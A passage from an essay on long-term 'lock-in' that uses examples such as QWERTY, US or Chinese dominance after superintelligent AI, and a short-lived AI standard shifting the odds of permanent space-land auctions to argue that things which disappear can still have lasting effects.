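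Without such an ability, Hanson expects a cycle in which small religious groups with many children eventually replace the world culture, then become rich and peaceful and start to drift themselves. This cycle might last even if no norm did, and it could still count as lock-in, as a cycle of boom and bust could.

### Lasting consequences of things that disappear

Definitions that require a lasting feature, such as the one in *What is lock-in*, leave out things that disappear but permanently affect what comes later. Typebars, for example, helped determine the QWERTY layout, which people still use on phones with no moving keys. MacAskill gives the example of whether the United States or China becomes the dominant power after superintelligent AI is created. The dominant country's system of government might later change completely, but the world could still be very different from how it would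 have been if the other country had become dominant.

A short-lived standard can have a lasting effect by changing the probability of a permanent outcome. Suppose two AI standards compete, and whichever wins lasts only ten years. During that time, governments choose a permanent system for allocating land in space. They have a 70% chance of choosing auctions if the first standard wins and a 30% chance if the second does. Which standard wins therefore changes the probability of permanent auctions by 40 percentage points.

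The wash-out objection applies to consequences too. If the governments could revise their choice, and only 90% of the difference survived each century, about 14 points would remain after 1,000 years and almost nothing after 10,000. But in MacAskill's scenario of strong defences, the first owners of other star systems could keep them indefinitely. Anything that affected who was rich or powerful during the first years of settlement, including a standard that soon disappeared, could then affect who owned those systems for as long as the defences held.
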